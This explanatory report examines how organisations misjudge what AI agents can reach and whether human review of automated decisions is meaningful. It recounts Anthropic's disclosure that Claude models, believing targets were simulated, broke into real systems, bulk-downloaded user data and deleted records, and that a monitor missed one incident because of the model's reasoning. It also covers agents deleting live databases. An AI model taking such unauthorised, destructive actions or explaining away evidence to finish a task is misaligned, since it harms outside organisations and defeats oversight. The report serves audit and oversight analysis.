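| Date in 2026 | What happened | Incidents Anthropic knew about |
|---|---|---|
| January | A Claude model breaks into real systems during a test | 0 |
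| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic later disclosed in July | 0 |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cybersecurity tests | 0 |
| 24 July | The review identifies three incidents | 3 |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account | 3 |
| August | Staff find the January incident while gathering records for an outside investigator | 4 |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports that a much wider search has found no other case as serious | 4 |

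About six months passed between the first known incident and the discovery. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic had records of its models' actions throughout this period, and it acknowledges that reviewing them more thoroughly, using live monitoring, or checking the connections before each test would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

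Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (end of August 2026) adds that the lab had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The July review covered 141,006 runs (separate attempts at a test), and the three incidents involved six of them. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Trying to open an ordinary website from each test environment would probably have revealed the open connections on the first try.

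The same document shows how a careful organisation can overlook one area. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen security, which included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The lab writes that this work missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It had relied largely on the environment's configuration to secure those evaluations, with no further defence if the configuration was wrong.

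### The search that missed a case

The figure of 141,006 is the number of runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have gone online, not the number in which it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the review relied on an AI agent to search the records and missed a set from other runs that also had internet access. The missed records included those of the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on a mistaken belief about what Claude could reach when it ran the tests, and a second such mistake then limited its search for the consequences.

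Staff found the missing records in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The lab then widened its search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, roughly 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This design was much better because it looked for traces of actual connections and didn't depend on anyone's belief about which machines were offline.

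The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to test a search well. A scan with an independent 50% chance of catching each case would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also tested some of its newer monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. They would have missed one, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as having no real stakes.

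Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carried only a short response from Irregular, which said its own investigation was continuing. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which will have access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The admissions in Anthropic's account are more credible than the reassurances, since a company gains little by reporting that its first search missed a case.

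### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. On this view, the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By the end of August, the lab described both a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

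In the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of the July explanation, conceding that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs because its only evidence was the models' own statements. The researchers had since restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its run, after editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

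The July explanation had the same weakness as a survey answer, because the lab had in effect asked the system why it acted as it did and accepted its account without checking it against other evidence.

Under both explanations, the harm required an open connection, and Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. The September explanation gives labs more reason to rely on closed connections. Accurate instructions might have been enough to stop models that were only misinformed, but if a model tends to explain away evidence that it should stop, the lab can't count on instructions and has to make sure that the model can't connect.

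In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of failure, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so they knew what it could reach, but they were surprised by what it did.

### Live data

Many deployers give agents access to live data. Stein reports that agents in live use have mistakenly deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. They could do this because they had tools for irreversible actions, such as running code and modifying databases. Stein does not describe what the deployers had believed about their agents' access, so these cases show that the agents could do harm, but not that anyone had misjudged what they could reach.

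In one of Anthropic's incidents, the lab mistakenly believed that Claude Opus 4.7 could reach nothing outside a fictional network. According to the July account, the model had obtained access to a real company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. The September account adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

A deployer could make a similar mistake without an outside supplier or a network fault. Suppose a software company records in its inventory that its coding agent works only on a test database. The company has given the agent standing instructions to leave the live customer database alone. The agent runs on an engineer's laptop, under the engineer's account. Months earlier, the engineer saved the password for the live database in a settings file there. A tester now tries each route the agent could use.

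| Route | Reach according to the inventory | What the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| Database tool | Test database only | Opens the test database and cannot open the live one |
| Command line | Runs the company's software tests | The saved password opens the live database, with permission to delete |
| Web access | None | An outside website loads normally |
| Browser | Not listed | The engineer is still logged in to the hosting company's control panel |

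Someone who checked only the database tool would think the inventory was right. The agent may never look for the password, and the instruction probably makes the agent less likely to use it. But if the agent finds the password while fixing a fault, no control will stop it from deleting customer records. The agent's permitted autonomy therefore includes deleting the live database, while the company's stated autonomy for it covers changes to test data.

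### Intended reach and real reach

Intended reach is what an organisation wants a system to be able to access, and real reach is what the system can access in practice. Policies, design documents, contracts and written instructions to a model all describe intended reach. They can affect real reach, for example when an engineer removes a password because a policy requires it, but they are not evidence that anyone did so. Anthropic's instructions to its models contained a sentence about internet access that was false in the environments concerned, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the instructions more carefully.

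The lab has since changed how it words such instructions. Its guidance to outside testers recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. The new wording remains valid even if the machine is misconfigured, and it gives the model no false reason to think that a real website is simulated. Because the wording doesn't block internet access, the guidance also asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to monitor each run in real time.

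A test of what an agent can reach has to use the agent's own machine, account and tools. If a security officer tries to open the live database from another computer and fails, the agent may still be able to open it, because the officer tested only their own access. The test should also be harmless. For instance, the software company could put a dummy record in the live database and check whether a command from the agent's environment can change it.

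If the command changes the dummy record, the agent can definitely reach the live database. If it fails, the tester has shown only that this route was closed that day, and the agent may have others. A tester can try every route when the agent has only a few narrow tools, but nobody can list them all when it has a browser or can run code, so failing to find an open route then deserves less confidence.

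Anthropic's guidance addresses this partly by having the model itself look for ways out. Before an evaluation, testers ask the model to examine its environment for weaknesses and then try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They run this test under close supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The model may find routes that a person would not think of. A more capable model could later find routes that the tested one missed, so an upgrade is a reason to test again, as is any new tool or credential.

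The inventory is more useful if it also records how the organisation knows each fact. "No internet access (supplier's assurance, January)" and "no internet access (connection attempted and refused, 3 June)" describe the same intended reach, but only the second is based on a test. The difference would matter a lot in UK finance, where many firms rely on vendor assurances. An auditor with limited time could start by checking assurances about systems that can delete data, move money or contact customers.

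For some routes, the organisation will decide that the agent needs the access and will require a person to approve each use. The auditor can confirm from the settings that the agent has to wait for approval, but can't tell from a list of systems whether the approver ever refuses a request.

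## Testing whether human review decides anything

To find out whether a reviewer affects outcomes, an auditor has to follow individual decisions through the review and establish what the reviewer saw, what they could change and what they did. The ICO attempted something close to this in its report on recruitment of 31 March 2026. It asked employers that use scoring tools whether the tool supports a person's decision or makes the decision.

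The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, according to the *Introduction* to its report. It found them through web searches and case studies on the websites of more than ten tool providers, then checked their privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. It held 16 video meetings and 21 discussions by correspondence between March 2025 and January 2026. Employers took part voluntarily, though the ICO kept the right to act on serious breaches. They explained how they used their tools and provided documents such as risk assessments, and some gave demonstrations.

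The ICO chose employers that already looked likely to automate decisions, which is another reason not to treat its findings as a rate for all UK employers. It studied the employers' processes but not the outcomes for applicants, so its conclusions are informed judgements about how each process probably worked, not measured rates of review.

Most of the employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand the candidates who would go forward. The ICO judged that 16 of the 37 employers it contacted (43%) were likely to be making automated decisions, although its summary of why it disagreed with employers can give the impression that most were mistaken. The share would be somewhat higher among employers still using such tools, since a few of the 37 said they had given them up. The ICO told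 the others that it had seen no clear evidence of automated decisions, which is weaker than finding that a person considered every applicant. All 16 have agreed to act on its recommendations.

### Why review disappears for rejected applicants

In the ICO's case of red, amber and green scores, the manager had been trained to review every score but only glanced at the red candidates. An auditor who read only the training material would have concluded that a person considered every candidate. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers, and employers could not consistently show how they guarded against this when many people applied.

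Attention fades in any repetitive check, but hiring managers have an extra reason to skip low-scoring applications. Their task is to fill a post, and reading a high-scoring application helps with that, while reading a low-scoring one rarely changes who gets the job. Managers will also find out within months if they hire an unsuitable person, but they will probably never hear about a suitable person they rejected.

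The measures that employers use also miss wrongful rejections. In the ICO's *Key findings*, employers reported three main benefits from automated recruitment: faster hiring, more engaged candidates in the final stages and better retention of the people they hired. A tool could improve all three while wrongly rejecting many applicants.

The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc, the background-checking company that ran the survey, sells to this market, so the figure needs some caution, but the question was at least specific. An employer who says that "a person makes our hiring decisions" may be thinking only of the people it hired, and not of the applicants it rejected automatically.

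Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications for 100 graduate jobs, about the size of a recruitment drive in an ICO example. A tool scores every application. Recruiters read the 500 with the highest scores, hire 100 of those applicants and reject everyone else.

| | Hired | Rejected | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person read the file | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Nobody read the file | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
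| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool appointed nobody, and the company can truthfully say that a person reviewed every hire. But the tool rejected 9,500 of the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants (96%) without anyone reading their files.

An auditor who samples only the people hired could easily miss this. If asked for evidence that somebody read the applications of 20 new employees, the company will produce it for all 20, but among 20 rejected applicants picked at random, on average fewer than one will have had their file read. The sample has to come from everyone who applied, and the auditor should report the results for hires and rejections separately.

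Human review at a later stage doesn't necessarily affect the outcome. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* discusses a process that presents a video stage to candidates as genuine when an earlier test has already determined the result, so whoever watches the videos cannot change it. An auditor could check for this by comparing when the system fixed each outcome with when a person first opened the file.

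### The test in Article 22A

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, distinguishes real human review from nominal review. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted this article, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The rules apply to significant decisions, which have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The ICO considers recruitment decisions likely to qualify.

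The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as how well a candidate fits a job. Ministers can also declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not involve meaningful human involvement, so which cases count could change even if reviewers do nothing differently.

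The ICO's interpretation, with its conditions about timing, authority, competence and real consideration, gives an auditor more to work with. Each condition can fail separately:

- **Timing.** Employers' staff often help to configure a tool, for instance by choosing how much weight it gives to adaptability. The ICO does not count this as involvement in a decision, because it happens long before any candidate applies.
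- **Authority.** In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades. It had an external advisory group, but the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that this group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.
- **Competence.** A recruiter who sees only a number cannot tell whether it is right. In the ICO's example of a process that passes the test, the recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can also consult other material such as CVs.
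- **Consideration.** The manager with the red candidates had the authority to progress any of them and could read their answers, but did not stop to consider whether the scores were right.

An auditor can check the first two conditions from documents and settings, and much of the third by looking at the reviewer's screen. Evidence of consideration is harder to find, because a thoughtful approval and a careless one leave the same record, but an Austrian court has accepted some indirect evidence. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London councils, lists the controls that counted against a finding of solely automated processing. They included training advisers to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny of results, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the people concerned. Discussion is fairly good evidence, since an adviser who has to explain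 a result in person has a reason to look at it first. Training is weaker evidence, as the ICO's case of the trained manager shows.

The test does not cover every automatic rejection. Many employers start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and reject anyone who gives a disqualifying answer. The ICO does not treat that result as a decision, because the system applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything. In the example of the 10,000 applicants, the auditor should therefore exclude anyone who failed such a question before counting unread rejections.

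The same Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The manager in the ICO's case had that opportunity with every red candidate, so the rejections would not count as entirely automated under this test. The looser test concerns permitted autonomy, which an auditor can read from the settings, whereas Article 22A comes much closer to testing exercised autonomy. Many employers seem to have answered the ICO as if the looser test applied to them.

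EU law had already rejected nominal review. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". The employers in the ICO's study gave managers a real task, and the managers did part of it, so the employers may not have fabricated anything.

### When a score is itself the decision

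A deployer may also buy a score from another company and argue that the seller only supplied information. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

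The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the word "decision" in the law is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and that the calculation is automated. It also reasoned that the score significantly affects the person, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

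The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no way to enforce her right to an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it had reached the score and the bank generally would not know.

A UK court does not have to follow the 2023 EU judgment, though it may take it into account. The ruling is useful to auditors mainly because it shifts attention from the reviewer's job description to how strongly the outcome depends on the score. They can start by comparing scores with outcomes. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants with scores below a certain line and 5% of those above it, the score probably plays a determining role.

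A close match between credit scores and loan decisions doesn't prove that a bank relied on the scores. A loan officer who never saw them might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score after studying each applicant's income and debts, because the score reflects the same facts. An auditor could look for applicants whose other evidence conflicts with their score. If the bank refuses people with low scores even when their income and savings are excellent, it is deciding by the score.

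### The employers' side

Reviewing every applicant takes a lot of time. In the graduate recruitment example, if a proper review takes six minutes, reading the 9,500 unread files would take 950 hours, or about 25 weeks of full-time work for one person. Most of those reviews would probably confirm the rejections. The workload may also be growing, since the ICO notes that candidates now use generative AI to produce applications more easily, which leaves employers with more to process.

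Automated recruitment tools have advantages for applicants too. The ICO accepts that they can process large numbers of applications quickly and consistently. A recruiter tired after reading thousands of applications might well be less fair than the tools. In research the ICO commissioned, members of the public were generally comfortable with automated CV filtering and accepted that automation could reduce bias, but they worried that it could also introduce new biases and were warier of tools that profile personality.

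The law also does not require a person to review every application. Article 22A only determines which rules apply. If a significant decision is solely automated, the employer must tell the applicant about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Otherwise, an employer can either give every candidate a meaningful human review or automate the decision with these safeguards.

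This choice is fairly new. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the 2025 Act replaced a general prohibition, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules are not retroactive, and the ICO finished its talks just before they took effect, so the employers' decisions during the talks fell under the old prohibition. Employers then had good reason to keep a person in the process, or at least to believe they had done so. The EU has not loosened its recruitment rules in the same way, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

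The safeguards can take far less time than full review. If 2% of the 9,500 applicants whose files no one read asked for a person to reconsider their case, and each request took half an hour, the company would need 95 hours, a tenth of the time needed to read every file. With so few cases, it could review each one properly.

An employer that doesn't think it is making automated decisions has no reason to offer the safeguards, and the ICO found that employers had not put them in place because they did not believe the rules applied. Many did have ordinary procedures for challenging a recruitment decision, which the ICO calls a good basis to build on. But most of the privacy information it reviewed was too general to tell candidates how the process worked. A rejected applicant who assumes that a recruiter read the application is less likely to ask for a human review, and so goes without both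 the review the employer describes and the rights meant to replace it.

So the employers have a strong case for automating some decisions, but not for describing them as human decisions. In the example, the company could accurately say that its recruiters choose among the top 500 and that the tool rejects the rest.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or reject, seems to show whether reviewers matter. Many organisations have this figure, which is easy to calculate because the software usually records both the recommendation and the final decision. A critic sees a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping, while a vendor sees it as proof that the system is accurate.

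From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. A clerk entered each person's answers to a questionnaire, and the software scored the answers and recommended a group based on the total. People in the third group could get very little help. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that the tool was designed only to advise, leaving the final decision to the clerk.

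Clerks changed fewer than 4% of the software's recommendations. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why clerks were so reluctant to overrule software they often criticised. They concluded that the reluctance depended on policy and on how the offices worked. The software's design may have contributed, because clerks had to justify departing from a recommendation but not accepting one.

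The low rate doesn't seem to reflect great confidence in the tool. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-centre staff called it useless for their everyday work. This isn't an error rate, because a tool can be useless without being wrong. But it makes it harder to assume that staff agreed with the tool in the 96% of cases where they accepted its output.

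But the 4% override rate leaves out some decisions that people made. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff also worked around the software without openly correcting it. A clerk who thought somebody belonged in the second group could choose questionnaire answers that would lead the software to recommend it, then accept the recommendation. The records would show no override even though a person had determined the result. According to GISWatch, some staff adjusted the group to suit the unemployed person, others treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and many left the final decision to the computer. The national override rate combined all of these practices.

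In 2018 Poland's constitutional court ruled against the system because the government had used a ministerial regulation to set out the types of personal data involved, when the constitution required a statute. The government stopped using the system a year later. The case shows that a nominally advisory tool can determine most outcomes for years, but the court did not object to the low override rate, so the ruling is not evidence that a court will treat one as unlawful.

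Often no figure is available for how frequently reviewers follow an AI tool. In 2017 the police in Durham, in northern England, introduced a tool that classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision. The EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool and calls this a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It doesn't say how frequently they followed it, and frequent agreement alone would not establish automation bias, because officers who examined every case independently would also frequently agree with a tool that was usually right.

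The same ambiguity affects every override rate, however precisely an organisation measures it. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they change by mistake. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An organisation that knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns, so very different combinations of the three can produce the same rate. The table shows three invented systems that each make 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations.

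| System and reviewers | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs changed | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 2% of the time, with perfect reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Wrong 20% of the time, with reviewers who catch a tenth of errors | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, with reviewers who change 2% of outputs at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 2% | 116 |

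The first organisation has an excellent check, and the second has hardly any. In the third, reviewers spoil more decisions than they fix. All three could report that "reviewers overrode the system in 2% of cases".

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 10% to 2% over a year, the vendor may have improved the system, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A high rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, since the system may be poor, or the reviewers may distrust a good one.

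If reviewers change 2% of outputs, removing them would alter at most 2% of outcomes, barring workarounds like those in Poland, because the other 98% already end up as the system recommended. Reviewers may still have checked that 98%. In the first organisation, a person considered every recommendation and would have caught an error in any of them.

The EDPS proposes that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as though it were operating autonomously and design its oversight accordingly. It calls this a "presumption of automation by default" and offers it as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law. The presumption would be unfair to the first organisation, whose reviewers are doing their job, but that organisation could rebut it fairly easily by having someone else check a sample of the outputs its reviewers approved.

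In the first organisation, a random sample of 50 approved outputs would contain no errors. In the second, 180 of the 980 approved outputs are wrong, so the same sample would contain about nine errors, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 10,000. In the third, the sample would contain about five. The people checking the sample should not see the system's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, or they may just agree too. Seeded error tests, which place known wrong outputs among the real ones, more directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

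Both methods need somebody who can tell when an output is wrong. That is fairly easy for a refund under a clear policy. It is harder in hiring, because nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. A second recruiter can judge only whether the application met the published criteria, and two careful recruiters may disagree about that. The employer can still check whether anyone opened the file, which is enough to show that no person reviewed the 9,500 applicants in the example.

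## Why reviewers stop checking

A reviewer who once caught nearly all of a system's errors may later catch only a tenth of them. Suppose an accounts clerk approves the payments that an AI agent proposes. She gets 100 requests a day, of which one on average is wrong, and she needs four minutes to check each request against the invoice. Checking them all takes her six hours and 40 minutes a day, and on average she finds one error.

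If the reviewer skips a check, there is a 99% chance the payment was fine anyway. She could skip ten in a row and still have about a 90% chance of missing nothing. When she does let a wrong payment through, she may never hear about it, because a supplier who received too much has little reason to complain. From her experience, checking seems a waste of time, and for almost any single request it is. So she starts to skim, and later she approves requests from familiar suppliers without opening the invoice. After a year, the checks she still makes also catch less, because the agent now does the work that used to teach her what suppliers normally charge.

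### A job that suits people badly

Researchers described most of these steps long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they can in industrial plants and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use and operators need them most when the plant is behaving strangely. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

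She also pointed out that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The clerk can at least compare a payment with an invoice, but she would have no practical way to check a fraud score that the agent had calculated from thousands of transactions.

The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to approvals, because a request interrupts the reviewer and requires an answer. But a reviewer can answer without looking at the evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, connects this problem with the one Bainbridge described. Researchers had usually studied complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, separately from automation bias, but the paper explains both in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people have several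 tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Most reviewers have other work to do, so they would be prone to it.

Expertise doesn't necessarily protect reviewers. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

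Automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In a randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they already viewed AI favourably. Many approval screens add the same kind of effort by letting people accept with one click but asking them to explain a refusal, much as the Polish job centres did with their clerks.

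### What people miss in experiments

In 2026 several research teams tested how well people check the work of AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality, but participants still handed in 43 of 71 such programs (61%) without fixing the defect. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

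Beginners fixed 17% of these hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. If people who rely on agents lose programming skill, they will probably also get worse at checking the agents' code. The study did not follow anybody over time, so it can't show whether they lose that skill.

Each participant also had two tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the tests. Overall, these failures did not make participants more careful afterwards. They fixed 39% of the hidden defects they met before a visible failure and 40% of those they met after one. The failures may have had a brief effect, since participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The one-in-11 figure comes from just six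 people.

Feedback on missed errors may help more. Halfway through the study, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had really performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the gain. The accounts clerk rarely gets this kind of feedback.

Reviewers can also fail because the approval screen leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so a prompt that shows only this last step looks harmless however carefully the reviewer reads it.

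The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each of four groups saw a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
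| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. People with the shortest prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Boredom can hardly explain this, because sessions lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests were unsafe. More attentive reviewers might not have done much better with the same screen.

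Uninformative prompts may also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on auto-approve in 80 of these, and 31 involved uninformative prompts, so some evidently involved both. A prompt to approve a setup script, for example, looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything.

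### Better displays and fewer prompts

People may miss errors because the agent's record is long and tedious, in which case a clearer display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. The original display listed the agent's steps, and people using it missed small errors that mattered. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. It estimated a child's price in six of the runs, and only three of the users noticed.

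The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again or ask for help.

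Showing reviewers fewer prompts also did not improve their checking in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve or reject every action let through 40% of the seven. Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask or never do it. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Even counting the actions that their rules blocked automatically, this group let through about 60% of the seven.

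Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Among people who saw every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were away. Yan also recruited part of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out fatigue in a person who answers hundreds. The result does suggest that a company can't assume people will read prompts carefully just because there are fewer of them.

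### What the 93% figure leaves open

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says approval fatigue occurs when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Most of the prompts may have deserved acceptance, so the 93% figure alone doesn't measure that fatigue.

Like an override rate, the figure would be the same whether users picked out the harmful requests or refused the same number at random. A single average also can't show whether users' attention declined over time. Showing that would require knowing which requests were harmful and whether users accepted more of them late in a session than at the start.

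### How developers review agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used agents every day. Experienced users may move from approving each action to monitoring the agent's work as a whole, but these developers rarely watched their agents in real time. They mostly reviewed the finished work, and the researchers identified four shortcuts:

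- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

The hidden defects in the Python study passed the tests, and participants in the web-browsing studies often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. Trusting the agent is especially risky in unfamiliar areas, where the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

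The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and that view has some merit. If developers read everything, and reread it after each correction, they would lose much of the time the agent saves. Many of them also gave agents small tasks that were fairly easy to check at the end. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, explaining that colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. This fits the finding that accountability affects automation bias.

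Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and all had chosen to talk about their habits. The interviews are good evidence that skilled people use these shortcuts, but they can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many errors get through.

### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that overseeing AI damages the abilities it requires. Theirs is a position paper that relies on existing research. They cite studies that link extended use of AI with weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models, and developers' complaints that reviewing agents is stultifying. They also cite the interview study of developers, which Passi worked on too, so the two papers aren't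 fully independent.

This evidence moderately supports the idea that people who hand over a task can lose some of the skill needed to check it. It supports the claim about oversight less strongly, because writing an essay with AI is quite different from approving an agent's actions. A direct test would follow reviewers for months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

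Mitchell and colleagues also describe a plausible feedback loop, which they present as a potential problem. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired reviewer's quick "yes" counts as a success. Training might then favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, and reviewers would check even less.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge a page, while someone supervising an agent has to authorise actions while a plan is still running. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't, and the participants in the Python study did improve after seeing their results.

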